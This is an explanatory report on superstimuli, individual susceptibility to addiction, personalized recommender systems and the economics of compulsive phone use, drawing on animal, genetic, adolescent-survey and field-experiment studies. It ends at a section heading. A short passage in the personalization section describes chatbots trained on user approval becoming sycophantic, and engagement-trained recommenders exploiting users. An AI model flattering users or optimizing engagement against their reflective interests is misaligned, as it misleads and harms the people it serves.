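# Individual susceptibility to superstimuli and AI systems that personalize

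## What superstimuli, compulsive use and personalization are

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimuli the response evolved for. Zoologists coined the term in the mid-twentieth century for dummies that drew stronger reactions from animals than the real objects did, and writers later applied it to sweets, video games and social media. People differ in which superstimuli they struggle to resist and how much. Many newer products also vary by user, because software uses data about each person to adjust what it shows or writes.

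### Tinbergen's experiments

The idea grew out of the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen's work with crude models of animals. In spring, a male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, develops a red belly and defends a territory against other males. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes placing models in more than 20 of these territories, some with red undersides and others silver like a female. The males attacked the red models much more intensely, and the exact shape hardly mattered. In courtship, they responded to the shape of the belly. They invariably courted a rough dummy with the swollen belly of a female full of eggs, but a dead stickleback with a normal belly affected them little.

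Tinbergen concluded that an innate response depends on a few "sign stimuli" and that the animal ignores most other things it can see. The effects of these stimuli add together. For example, a male grayling butterfly seldom chases a white model that glides past, but painting the model dark or making it flutter is equally effective at getting him to chase it more often. The animal's internal state also contributes to the total, and the animal responds once the total passes a threshold.

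Individuals can respond differently to the same dummy. A strongly motivated animal responds to poor dummies that others ignore, and Tinbergen cites a captive robin that mated with a dead companion. Responses also depend on experience. A male cichlid fish raised alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males raised among their own kind courted only live females.

The swollen dummy drew a stronger response than a realistic fish, but that fish lacked the crucial cue, so the result doesn't show that the dummy would beat the best natural stimulus. The better-known case comes from gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched herring gulls responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, an object quite unlike a gull's head. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed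 Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test on a related species, using 31 incubator chicks that had never seen a parent. They pecked at the rod an average of 21.74 times per 30 seconds, about 27% more than the 17.13 times they pecked at a flat card model of an adult's head. This doesn't show that the rod would beat a living parent.

Ghirlanda and Enquist note in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that most changes to a familiar stimulus weaken the response and only certain new ones strengthen it, so the stronger response to an exaggerated cue needs explaining. One explanation is that natural selection shaped the chick's nervous system only through the few stimuli its ancestors met. None of them met a ringed red rod, so selection never corrected an excessive response to one. Another is that the response comes from a feeding preference, since worms and small fish can be long, reddish and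 ringed. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested a third, that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, where the spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the underside, which drew 16.23 pecks, no better than the ordinary side view. The feeding explanation had somewhat more support, because chicks also chose food items that shared features with the rod, but Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference for the rod was an accident of the nervous system.

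Learning can produce the same effect. If an animal learns that one colour brings food and a neighbouring colour does not, it often responds most strongly to a colour beyond the rewarded one, further from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. If that is right, two members of one species could have different superstimuli because they learned different things.

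Repetition also changes how strongly an animal responds to a stimulus, and this once distorted Tinbergen's own results. In an experiment on the colour of the bill patch, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed the design, which presented the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the figures. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with both equal and unequal presentation. The chicks pecked most at red when they saw every model equally often, but not when they saw the red model more often than the rest.

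### From gull chicks to candy bars

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applies the argument to people in The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed for life on the savannah, and that evolution has not kept pace with what people can now make. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier considered market incentives in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), using the example of a candy bar, which holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could find. That taste used to be a fair sign of healthy food, but manufacturers can now supply the taste alone. They have no equally strong incentive to make the bar healthy, because buyers cannot taste healthfulness.

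Yudkowsky's other main example is online games, which a few players had died playing after days without rest. Yudkowsky doubts that game makers will stop short of ruining their customers, even though those customers need jobs to pay the subscription, because a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. Both figures are hypothetical. Yudkowsky also argues that it takes effort to "just say no", because resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. The idea of a limited supply now has weaker support, since psychologists have had trouble reproducing the laboratory effect behind it, but the claim that resistance takes effort does not depend on that idea.

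A commenter on the essay pointed to a possible check on addictive games. The commenter had never bought World of Warcraft because they found certain games far more addictive than most people do. If enough vulnerable people did the same, the makers of the most addictive games would lose sales. But people can only protect themselves this way if they know what they are vulnerable to before they start, and if the product doesn't change afterwards.

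Products often change while people are using them. In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the investor and essayist Paul Graham (2010) writes that he avoided most addictions but succumbed to the Internet "because it became addictive while I was using it". He argues that technological progress makes things do more of what people want, and that the same process produces both better solar cells and the step from opium to heroin. The difference is whether people want to want the result. Customs eventually adapt, but Graham estimates that this took around 100 years with cigarettes, and he expects new temptations to arrive faster than that.

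Yudkowsky and Graham both argue from examples. Neither measured whether products have become harder to resist, and neither says much about why one player stops after an hour while another plays all night.

### Liking, wanting and addiction

Graham loosely calls anything people like too much "addictive", but research needs finer distinctions. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting is the motivation to get it. A person can keep wanting something that no longer gives much pleasure. Graham's phrase "want to want" adds the person's judgement of their own wanting. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish they didn't.

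Heavy use is defined only by amount, while compulsive use continues against the person's own intention or despite harm to them. A retired chess player who plans five hours of online games a day, and enjoys them, is a heavy user but not a compulsive one. Someone who opens a video app every night after resolving to quit is using it compulsively, even though they watch for only 20 minutes. Logged hours therefore cannot show how many users are compulsive.

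Economists usually study something milder, the self-control problem, which means using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance. People who know they have this problem may want a commitment device, a restriction they place on their own later choices, such as an app limit they cannot lift until morning. Habit formation means that use today raises use later. It need not involve a self-control problem and can be welcome, as with language lessons.

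Diagnosed addiction is narrower still. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, recognizes one behavioural addiction, gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine signs within a year, such as repeated failed attempts to stop and returning to win back losses. The manual lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, in effect since 2022, recognizes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Neither manual has a diagnosis of social media addiction. People can still use social media compulsively, but clinicians have no agreed threshold for this, so researchers who report "addiction" in surveys choose their own cut-offs.

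### Systems that personalize

Personalization means changing a system's output according to data about the individual user. Every's *The Addiction Economy* applied Graham's argument to TikTok, which gives each viewer a different feed of short videos. Cigarettes, heroin and World of Warcraft, by contrast, are much the same for every buyer.

TikTok's feed depends on a recommender system, software that predicts how each user will respond to items and ranks them accordingly. It mostly predicts engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward score. If the score counts minutes watched, the training favours whatever lengthens the session, even if no engineer knows why it works.

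Developers can train chatbots in the same way on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Users sometimes approve of responses that don't benefit them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Some users are also gameable, meaning that a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

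A system that holds someone's attention may simply have found what that person enjoys. This report uses "exploit" for the harmful case, a pairing of stimulus and person in which the pull of the stimulus exceeds the value the person would give it on reflection. The same slot machine can therefore be an exploit for one visitor and dull for another. Engagement is a rough measure of pull, but logs don't record what people value on reflection, so researchers have to ask them or infer it from choices they make in advance.

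### Shared appeal and personal appeal

An item's pull on a user has two parts:

pull on this user = shared appeal + personal appeal

Shared appeal is the average pull of the item across all users. Personal appeal is how far its pull on one user departs from that average, so for any item the personal appeals of all users sum to zero. Take two items and three users:

| Item | Pull on user 1 | Pull on user 2 | Pull on user 3 | Shared appeal | Personal appeal (users 1, 2, 3) |
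|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Y | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | +5, −2, −3 |

A generic system has to show everyone the same item. It picks X because X has a total pull of 18 and Y has only 12. A personalized system shows Y to the first user and X to the other two, which raises the total to 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. A company that tracked only the average would see a gain of one point per user, about 17%. But the whole gain comes from the first user, for whom the pull rises from 6 to 9, while the other two still see X.

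The table doesn't show whether the first user is better off. Suppose Y is a course of cello lessons, and the first user, the only cellist of the three, values it on reflection at 9 or more. Then the system has done a good job. Now suppose Y is a stream of betting tips, and the first user is trying to give up gambling and would on reflection value it at 1. The engagement data are the same, but this pairing is an exploit with a gap of eight points.

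Exploits don't require personalization, either. If all three users would value X at only 4 on reflection, the generic system exploits each of them by two points without any information about them, roughly as a candy bar does.

A person can also be more susceptible to all items equally, which does not affect which ones a recommender chooses. If every item pulls someone three points harder than average, personal appeal is +3 for both X and Y. X still ranks first, so data about this person would not change what the system shows, even though this may be the user most at risk from either item.

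Protection depends on how much of people's susceptibility is shared and how much is individual. If the same items lead nearly everyone to act against their own judgement, a designer can find those items by testing a modest panel of users, then change them for everyone at once. Such a panel will probably miss a weakness that only one user in a thousand has, and a weakness that rare will barely change an average. So do AI systems that personalize find weaknesses peculiar to one person, or only weaknesses that many people share, and which safeguards work against each?

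## Why some people become addicted and others do not

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it, though nicotine is an exception. *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2011) uses data from a large American survey that interviewed adults twice. For each drug, it estimates how the probability of dependence, roughly what people call addiction, grew with the years since first use among everyone who had ever used that drug. The website Drug Policy Facts quotes the paper's ten-year figures.

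| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within 10 years | Dependent at some point in life | Years until half the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

Nicotine and cocaine have nearly the same rate of dependence after ten years. Nicotine's rate later becomes much higher only because new cases keep appearing for decades, so a short study would rank the drugs differently from a long one. The differences between drugs seem to reflect how appealing each one is to people in general, although price, law and custom also affect how long people keep using a drug. People who took the same drug also ended up differently. The survey found higher risk among people with a psychiatric disorder or another dependence, but it relied on people's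 memories, and those who try cocaine already differ from those who don't.

### Rats with the same access to cocaine

Researchers can remove many of those differences by giving rats the same housing and the same drug. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004), Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza let rats give themselves cocaine over a long period and looked for three behaviours modelled on the diagnostic criteria for addiction: seeking cocaine when none was available, working unusually hard for a dose, and continuing to take it when a punishment came with it. Only a small proportion of the rats showed all three, and these rats were much more likely to relapse after withdrawal. The French science news site RTFlash gives the share as 17% and reports that the behaviours emerged between the second and third month.

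The exact share of addicted rats depends partly on how researchers define a positive result. *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a later study with the same three tests, counted a rat as positive on a test if it scored above the 60th percentile. That rule guarantees that about 40% of the rats are positive on each test, so no more than about 40% can be positive on all three. If the three behaviours were unrelated, about three of the 43 rats (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%) would be positive on all three tests and about nine would be positive on none. The actual numbers were eight and 15, so the behaviours do cluster in the same animals, but the finding that addicted rats are a minority is partly a result of this cutoff.

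The eight addicted rats in that study had taken no more cocaine in total than the eight unaffected rats the researchers compared them with, so exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. But in *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior*, the seven of 36 rats that met all three criteria were taking more cocaine by the end than the 11 that met none. Their heavier use could have caused their addiction or been a symptom of it.

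### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking

Some differences between rats show up before they have taken any drug. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) presented rats with a lever for eight seconds, then delivered food to a tray elsewhere, regardless of what the rats did. With training, some rats, called sign-trackers, ran to the lever as soon as it appeared and stayed with it until it was gone, then went to the tray. Others, called goal-trackers, went straight to the tray when they saw the lever and waited there.

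The team worked with two lines of rats that the laboratory had bred for 20 generations, one for high and one for low activity in unfamiliar surroundings. The active line consistently became sign-trackers and the other line goal-trackers. Both learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for each. But the lever was a stronger reward for the sign-tracking line in a later test without food, in which the rats could make it appear briefly by poking their noses into a hole. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much each line poked anyway.

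Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. They recorded from five rats of each line over six sessions. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine burst at the sight of the lever grew while the burst at the food shrank. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food persisted, and the response to the lever did not grow reliably. Eleven ordinary rats, six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers, showed the same two patterns.

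To test whether the rats needed dopamine to learn, the team gave some of them a dopamine-blocking drug for seven sessions, then tested them without it in the eighth. Rats from the sign-tracking line still did not go for the lever. Rats from the goal-tracking line went to the tray just as undrugged ones did, although they had seldom done so on the drug, so they had evidently learned what the lever meant while drugged. However, a later experiment, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, found that learning either response requires one type of dopamine receptor, D1, and that only sign-tracking also requires the D2 type. Dopamine therefore matters for both kinds of learning, but more for the kind that makes a cue attractive.

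This adds prediction to the earlier distinction between liking and wanting. Two animals can expect the same reward from the same cue, but only one of them may want the cue itself. If people differ in the same way, two people could both know that a notification sound means a new message, but only one would find it hard not to pick up the phone.

Sign-trackers also take up drugs more readily than goal-trackers, and they relapse more often when they meet a cue that used to accompany the drug. But a 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, reports that goal-trackers are more sensitive to the surroundings in which they took a drug, and that they relapse more than sign-trackers in response to signals that the drug is available. After intermittent access to cocaine, the behavioural differences between the two groups largely disappear. Pohořalá, Enkel and colleagues (2021), in *Sign-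 and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, put rats through prolonged cocaine use and the three addiction tests, and found that the results were unrelated to the rats' tracking scores. The trait seems better at predicting which cues will trigger relapse than whether an animal will become addicted.

Training conditions matter too. If food follows the lever only half the time, many rats shift towards sign-tracking and respond to the lever more. The review compares this to the unpredictable rewards of notifications and endless feeds. The comparison is plausible, but experiments on rats can't show how large the effect is in people using phones.

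Researchers usually distinguish human sign-trackers from goal-trackers by tracking their eye movements. Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026), in *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, showed 159 young volunteers a symbol for three seconds, after which a coin usually appeared elsewhere on the screen. About 14% looked mostly at the symbol (sign-trackers), 57% looked mostly at the place where the coin would appear (goal-trackers), and the rest fell in between. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, sign-trackers drank more alcohol. In the 2026 study, drinking did not differ significantly between the groups, and its correlation with sign-tracking was −0.06. Sign-trackers were somewhat more likely than the in-between group to look first at pictures of alcohol, but not significantly more likely than goal-trackers.

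That was a weak test, since only about 22 people counted as sign-trackers and the coins bought only badges on a screen. In another human study, *Toward a Translational Model of Sex‐Associated Pavlovian Phenotypes*, Degni and Garofalo (2025) found that women were more often sign-trackers than men, but they formed their groups by splitting the sample into thirds, which produces a group of sign-trackers whether or not a distinct type exists. The 2026 review concludes that it is too early to say that stable types exist in humans. It cites a four-month retest in which an eye-tracking measure was reliable for sign-tracking but had poor reliability for goal-tracking. It also notes that null results often appear in dissertations rather than journals, so published studies may overstate the link to impulsivity.

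### Is susceptibility general or specific?

A person may be prone to addiction in general or only to certain things. A company that personalizes its product could use data on a purely general susceptibility to decide whom to target, but not what to show each person.

Much of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, and if both kinds of pair grew up in equally similar surroundings, then the extra resemblance comes from genes. A rough estimate is:

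heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation in identical pairs − correlation in fraternal pairs)

With hypothetical correlations for alcohol dependence of 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.50, twice the difference. The same comparison works across drugs. If one twin's alcohol dependence predicts the other's cannabis dependence better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably contribute to both.

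Genome-wide studies search for the genetic variants themselves by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with and without a disorder. According to the review *Generalized genetic liability to substance use disorders*, twin and genome-wide studies both show that genetic risk overlaps heavily between substances, but that an important part is specific to each. A 2022 study by the same research group, led by Alexander Hatoum, found that a single common genetic factor fitted the data on problem use of alcohol, tobacco, cannabis and opioids well. In *Genome-wide meta-analyses of cross substance use disorders in European, African, and Latino populations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified 45 places in the genome with consistent effects across substances and ancestries. Because they searched specifically for shared variants, that count doesn't show how much of the total risk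 is shared.

The risk of a particular addiction can have a simple cause. Some people inherit a slow enzyme that makes alcohol cause flushing and nausea, which helps protect them from alcoholism but not from cigarette addiction. *Investigating predictors of problematic alcohol, cannabis, and nicotine use among legal users* found that, among people who used alcohol, cannabis and nicotine, impulsivity and dependence on the other substances were key predictors of dependence on each. The level of cannabis dependence accounted for 23.7% of the variation in alcohol dependence. That is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but more than three quarters of the variation comes from other causes and measurement error.

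Heritability is easy to misread. It is the share of the variation within a particular population that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance)

If the genetic and environmental variances are both 50, heritability is 50%. If living conditions become more equal and the environmental variance falls to 25, heritability rises to 67%, although nobody's genes have changed. A heritability of 50% does not mean that half of one person's addiction comes from their genes, or that treatment can remove only the other half. Whatever their genes, people do not become dependent on cocaine in a country that has none.

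Genetic studies support a largely general susceptibility to addiction, but they compare whole substances, while a recommender system chooses between individual videos. Two people who are equally susceptible overall could easily be vulnerable to different content, one to poker clips and the other to celebrity gossip, and no twin study of alcohol and cannabis would detect the difference. Sign-tracking research fits this possibility, because rats that were equally likely to become addicted still responded to different cues. Applying these drug findings to media remains an inference.

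### Circumstances and passing states

The cocaine experiments described so far gave rats little else to do. The review *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* explains that this matters a lot. In one experiment, rats had to choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the water, consistently over 15 days. Saccharin is itself something like a superstimulus, so the experiment compares two artificial rewards and doesn't show that a rat with a natural life would ignore cocaine.

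Experiments that offer rats company as an alternative to drugs better reflect ordinary life. *What does a dollar mean to you*, a paper on reward-based addiction treatment, summarizes work by Venniro and colleagues in which rats with a history of taking cocaine could press one lever for the drug or another for time with a companion. All of them chose the companion every time, unless the experimenters substantially delayed the meeting or added a punishment. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, published in 2026, reports that contact with young rats suppressed later drug seeking in rats that had been trained on cocaine or heroin for ten days.

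*Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* (2021) reviews experiments in which isolation, defeat by another animal or disrupted parental care generally led rodents to take more cocaine, alcohol, amphetamine or heroin later on. Rewarding social contact protected even rats that had taken drugs for a long time. People who start using drugs early in adolescence have a higher risk of a substance use disorder later, but a troubled home could cause both the early use and the disorder.

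Some changes in susceptibility are much faster. In an experiment cited in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, rats learned that a lever predicted a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When the experimenters then deprived them of salt, the rats were immediately attracted to the lever, without any new experience of it. Only the state of their bodies had changed. A gambler who is lonely, short of money or awake at three in the morning may likewise respond to an offer that would not have interested them a week earlier. A system that tracks behaviour from hour to hour might detect such changes, which a profile of fixed traits would miss.

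### How social media affects different adolescents

The best evidence on individual differences in response to media comes from Patti Valkenburg, Ine Beyens and their colleagues in the Netherlands. Instead of comparing heavy users with light ones, they question the same adolescents again and again and compare each with themselves. In simplified form, their model is:

mood now = usual mood + *a* × (earlier mood − usual mood) + *b* × (social media use − usual use)

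Each adolescent gets their own value of *b*. A negative value means that person tends to feel worse than usual when they use social media more than usual. In their larger studies, the researchers standardize *b* and treat values between −0.05 and +0.05 as little or no effect.

For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues surveyed adolescents six times a day for a week and collected 2,155 reports. After passive use, such as scrolling without posting, 46% of the adolescents felt better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. In a later three-week study, the group found negative effects in 28% of adolescents and positive effects in 26%.

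The newest results are much more negative. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) followed 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 for 100 days in early 2023. Every evening, the participants reported how long they had spent on their three main platforms and how happy they had felt. The effect of time on these platforms on happiness was negative for 64.3% of participants, negligible for 24.4% and positive for 11.3%. The effects depended heavily on the platform. For more than two thirds of TikTok users, more time on TikTok was associated with lower happiness, lower satisfaction with themselves and less closeness to friends. More time on Snapchat was associated with feeling closer to friends for 71.5% of its users.

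The choice of platforms may explain part of the change, because the group's earlier three-week studies covered only Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. The timing of the questions may explain more, because earlier studies asked about the past hour, when scrolling might still feel pleasant, and the new one asked about the whole day. Looking back in the evening, people may regret lost time, but they may also remember the bad moments most clearly.

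These estimates may not show that social media use affects happiness. The adolescents reported their use and their mood on the same evening, and the model did not include what else had happened that day. A quarrel at school could lead to both a low mood and three hours of TikTok. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* (2024) goes further and argues that the link lies between people rather than within them, with less happy people using social media differently. The 100-day study is evidence of a within-person link, but it does not establish whether use affects mood or mood affects use. The average link is also small, since a standardized estimate of −0.08 corresponds to less than 1% of the day-to-day variation in happiness.

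Estimates for single adolescents are noisier still. The participants filled in about 92 diaries each, and a simple correlation from 92 observations has a standard error of roughly 0.10, twice the cut-off that separates a negative effect from none. The researchers' statistical model reduces this noise by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. This is sensible, but with an average of −0.08, many people will get a negative estimate even if their own diaries provide little information. The 64.3% figure therefore describes the group reasonably well but is a poor guide to whether any one adolescent is negatively affected. The researchers also could not use simple traits to identify who was at risk, since the groups with different patterns of effects did not differ significantly in age or in how clear a sense of self the adolescents had, and the evidence on gender was weak.

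*Changing or stable* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these personal effects last. The study followed 297 pupils at one school for three weeks in late 2019 and again in June 2020, with up to 126 questionnaires per pupil each time. If sensitivity to social media were a lasting trait, the pupils who reacted worst in the first round should also have reacted worst in the second. The correlations between the two rounds were only 0.11 for well-being, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends. About half the pupils moved to a different category for well-being, and just 3% were negatively affected both times.

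The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two rounds. In the second round, the researchers measured social media use slightly differently and the pupils answered fewer questionnaires. Noise would also lower the correlations even if the true effects had not changed. So the study can't show that susceptibility is mostly a passing state, but it does show that three weeks of questionnaires are not enough to label a teenager as vulnerable.

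These studies also measure mood, which is different from compulsive use. A teenager can feel worse after an hour online and have no trouble stopping. Another may enjoy being online even when it leads to a failed exam. The amount of use had a correlation of 0.51 between the two rounds, which made it considerably more stable than the effect of use on mood.

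## The economics of compulsive use and of profiting from it

Economists have tried to measure self-control problems in minutes and dollars. Some also model the company selling the product, to work out when it earns more by learning which customers are susceptible.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows one consistent plan and takes future costs into account. They call a good potentially addictive for anyone who forms a habit of consuming it, a definition that covers jogging and religion as well as heroin. People who give little weight to future costs are more prone to harmful addictions.

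In this theory, a strong addiction has a tipping point above which use climbs to a high level and below which it fades to nothing. A temporary shock can therefore have a permanent effect. A soldier under extreme stress may drink enough to pass the tipping point and keep drinking after coming home, while someone with identical tastes who never went to war stays sober. The tipping point also explains why people often have to quit abruptly, since moderate use doesn't last.

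One objection is that addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that the misery often came first, for example after a divorce or a death, and that these people would be even unhappier without the drug. They also point out that smokers responded to news about long-term harm. They cite an estimate that cigarettes smoked per person fell by 34% in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

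The theory of rational addiction predicts that addicts will cut down as soon as they hear of a future price rise, because using less now will make it easier to use less later. Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, showed that earlier evidence for this was fragile, but they also found that cigarette consumption fell after US states passed a tax increase and before it took effect. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

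So smokers look ahead to some extent, but a person who looks ahead can still give in to temptation. This matters for policy because the rational theory justifies regulation only where addicts harm other people. A more direct test of that theory is whether people want to restrict themselves, since someone who follows one consistent plan has no reason to put a lock on their own phone.

### Adding temptation to habit

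Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, combine habit with temptation. In their model each person has a habit stock, *s*, which grows with use and fades over time. If *x* is use in one period, the stock in the next period is:

next *s* = ρ × (*s* + *x*)

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habits last longer. In dollars, the value of a period's use to the person is:

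value = (η/2)*x*² + ζ*xs* + φ*s* + (ξ − *p*)*x*

Here ξ is how much the person likes the app to begin with, and *p* is its price, which is usually zero. Because η is negative, each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The parameter ζ is how much an existing habit adds to the value of another hour, and φ is the habit's direct effect on the person's well-being, which can be good or bad.

That is the value as the person sees it beforehand. In the moment, they act as if it were higher by γ*x*, where γ is temptation in dollars per hour. γ is therefore how much the pull of an hour exceeds its value on reflection, the gap that defines an exploit.

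The model also allows for two mistakes. People may expect less temptation than they will actually feel. They may also choose as if today's use did not affect their future habits, even if they know that it does. If they ignore this effect completely and the price is zero, use settles at:

*x* = (ξ + γ) ÷ [−η − ζρ/(1 − ρ)]

Habit makes the denominator smaller, so it magnifies the effect of temptation. A simplified version with invented numbers, in minutes per day, is:

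use = (70 + temptation) ÷ 0.7

Dividing by 0.7 means that, once use has settled, every minute of use sustains another 0.3 minutes through habit.

| | Liking | Temptation | Habit | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Person 2 | 70 | 21 | 39 | 130 |
| Person 3 | 70 | 42 | 48 | 160 |

Without temptation, all three would use the app for 100 minutes. Temptation of 21 minutes adds 30 minutes in the long run, and temptation of 42 minutes adds 60. Habit works the same way for all three, but it adds the most minutes for the person with the largest self-control problem.

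### The 2020 experiment

To estimate these quantities, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, and announced the offer three weeks before it began. Independently, they gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait up to 20 minutes to extend it or could not extend it at all.

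The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. The group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than people without the offer in the three weeks after the payment ended, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks. This lasting reduction suggests habit formation, although Allcott and colleagues note that people might also have learned something or lost touch with online friends.

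The participants knew about the habit effect, since they predicted the lasting reduction quite accurately, but they hardly acted on it. A fully rational person would have started cutting down before the payments began. In the model, this early reduction is about 16 minutes a day, but the actual reduction in the second half of the waiting period was only about two minutes. Use fell more at the start of the waiting period, which is the opposite of what preparation would produce. The result counts against a purely rational account of phone use, though people may plan further ahead when the stakes are higher, as with cigarettes.

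Access to the time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Nobody paid the participants to set limits, yet 89% set one that was strict enough to matter at some point, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This demand for limits is hard to explain without a self-control problem. However, participants spent about half of the saved time on other apps on the same phone.

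The two treatments together give an estimate of temptation. A price of $2.50 an hour removed 55.9 minutes a day, and the limits removed 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks, so temptation is worth about:

$2.50 × 24.3 ÷ 55.9 = $1.09 per hour

Participants seemed to underestimate this temptation by about a quarter. Without habit, it would account for only 24 minutes of use a day. But those minutes build a habit, and when the model includes it, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

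The experiment did not show this doubling. The model predicted that the limits would reduce use more and more as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to payments. The 31% reduction therefore depends on the model, unlike the measured 16%. In one respect, the model's estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation, even though many people could extend them.

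These results are partly consistent with the rational view. Removing habit from the model would lower predicted use by 75 minutes a day, but the researchers don't count those minutes as harm, because a habit can also reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

### How much people differ

Individuals differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The 2022 revision of the original paper put the under-10-minute group at 26%.

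The researchers inferred this spread from how strict people's limits were, assuming that habit was equally strong in everyone. Someone who doesn't notice their own problem, and so sets no limit, therefore looks as if they have no problem. But the survey answers also varied widely. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Both treatments improved a combined measure of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who started with above-average addiction scores or an above-average wish to cut down.

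Participants set the strictest limits on Facebook, but the researchers did not record what people viewed there, so the experiment can't show which content caused the problem.

The 2026 brief includes several caveats. The experiment took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used their phones more, although their feelings about their phone use had changed little since 2019. Short-video feeds have become much more popular since then. The participants had chosen to take part and were not representative of American adults, but adjusting for their demographics makes the estimated effect larger. The surveys guided people through setting limits, so simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. The participants were adults with an average age of 34. The effects were similar among those under 30, but the experiment provides no direct evidence about teenagers.

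Allcott and colleagues put the average cost of overuse at a fairly modest $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. This adds up to roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. But they cite estimates that a single social media platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users, so people can use an app too much and still be better off with it than without it.

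However, the losses are more concentrated than the minutes. In a simple version of the model, a person with twice the temptation has twice as many excess minutes and loses twice as much per excess minute on average, so their total loss is four times as large.

### Why a company gains from telling people apart

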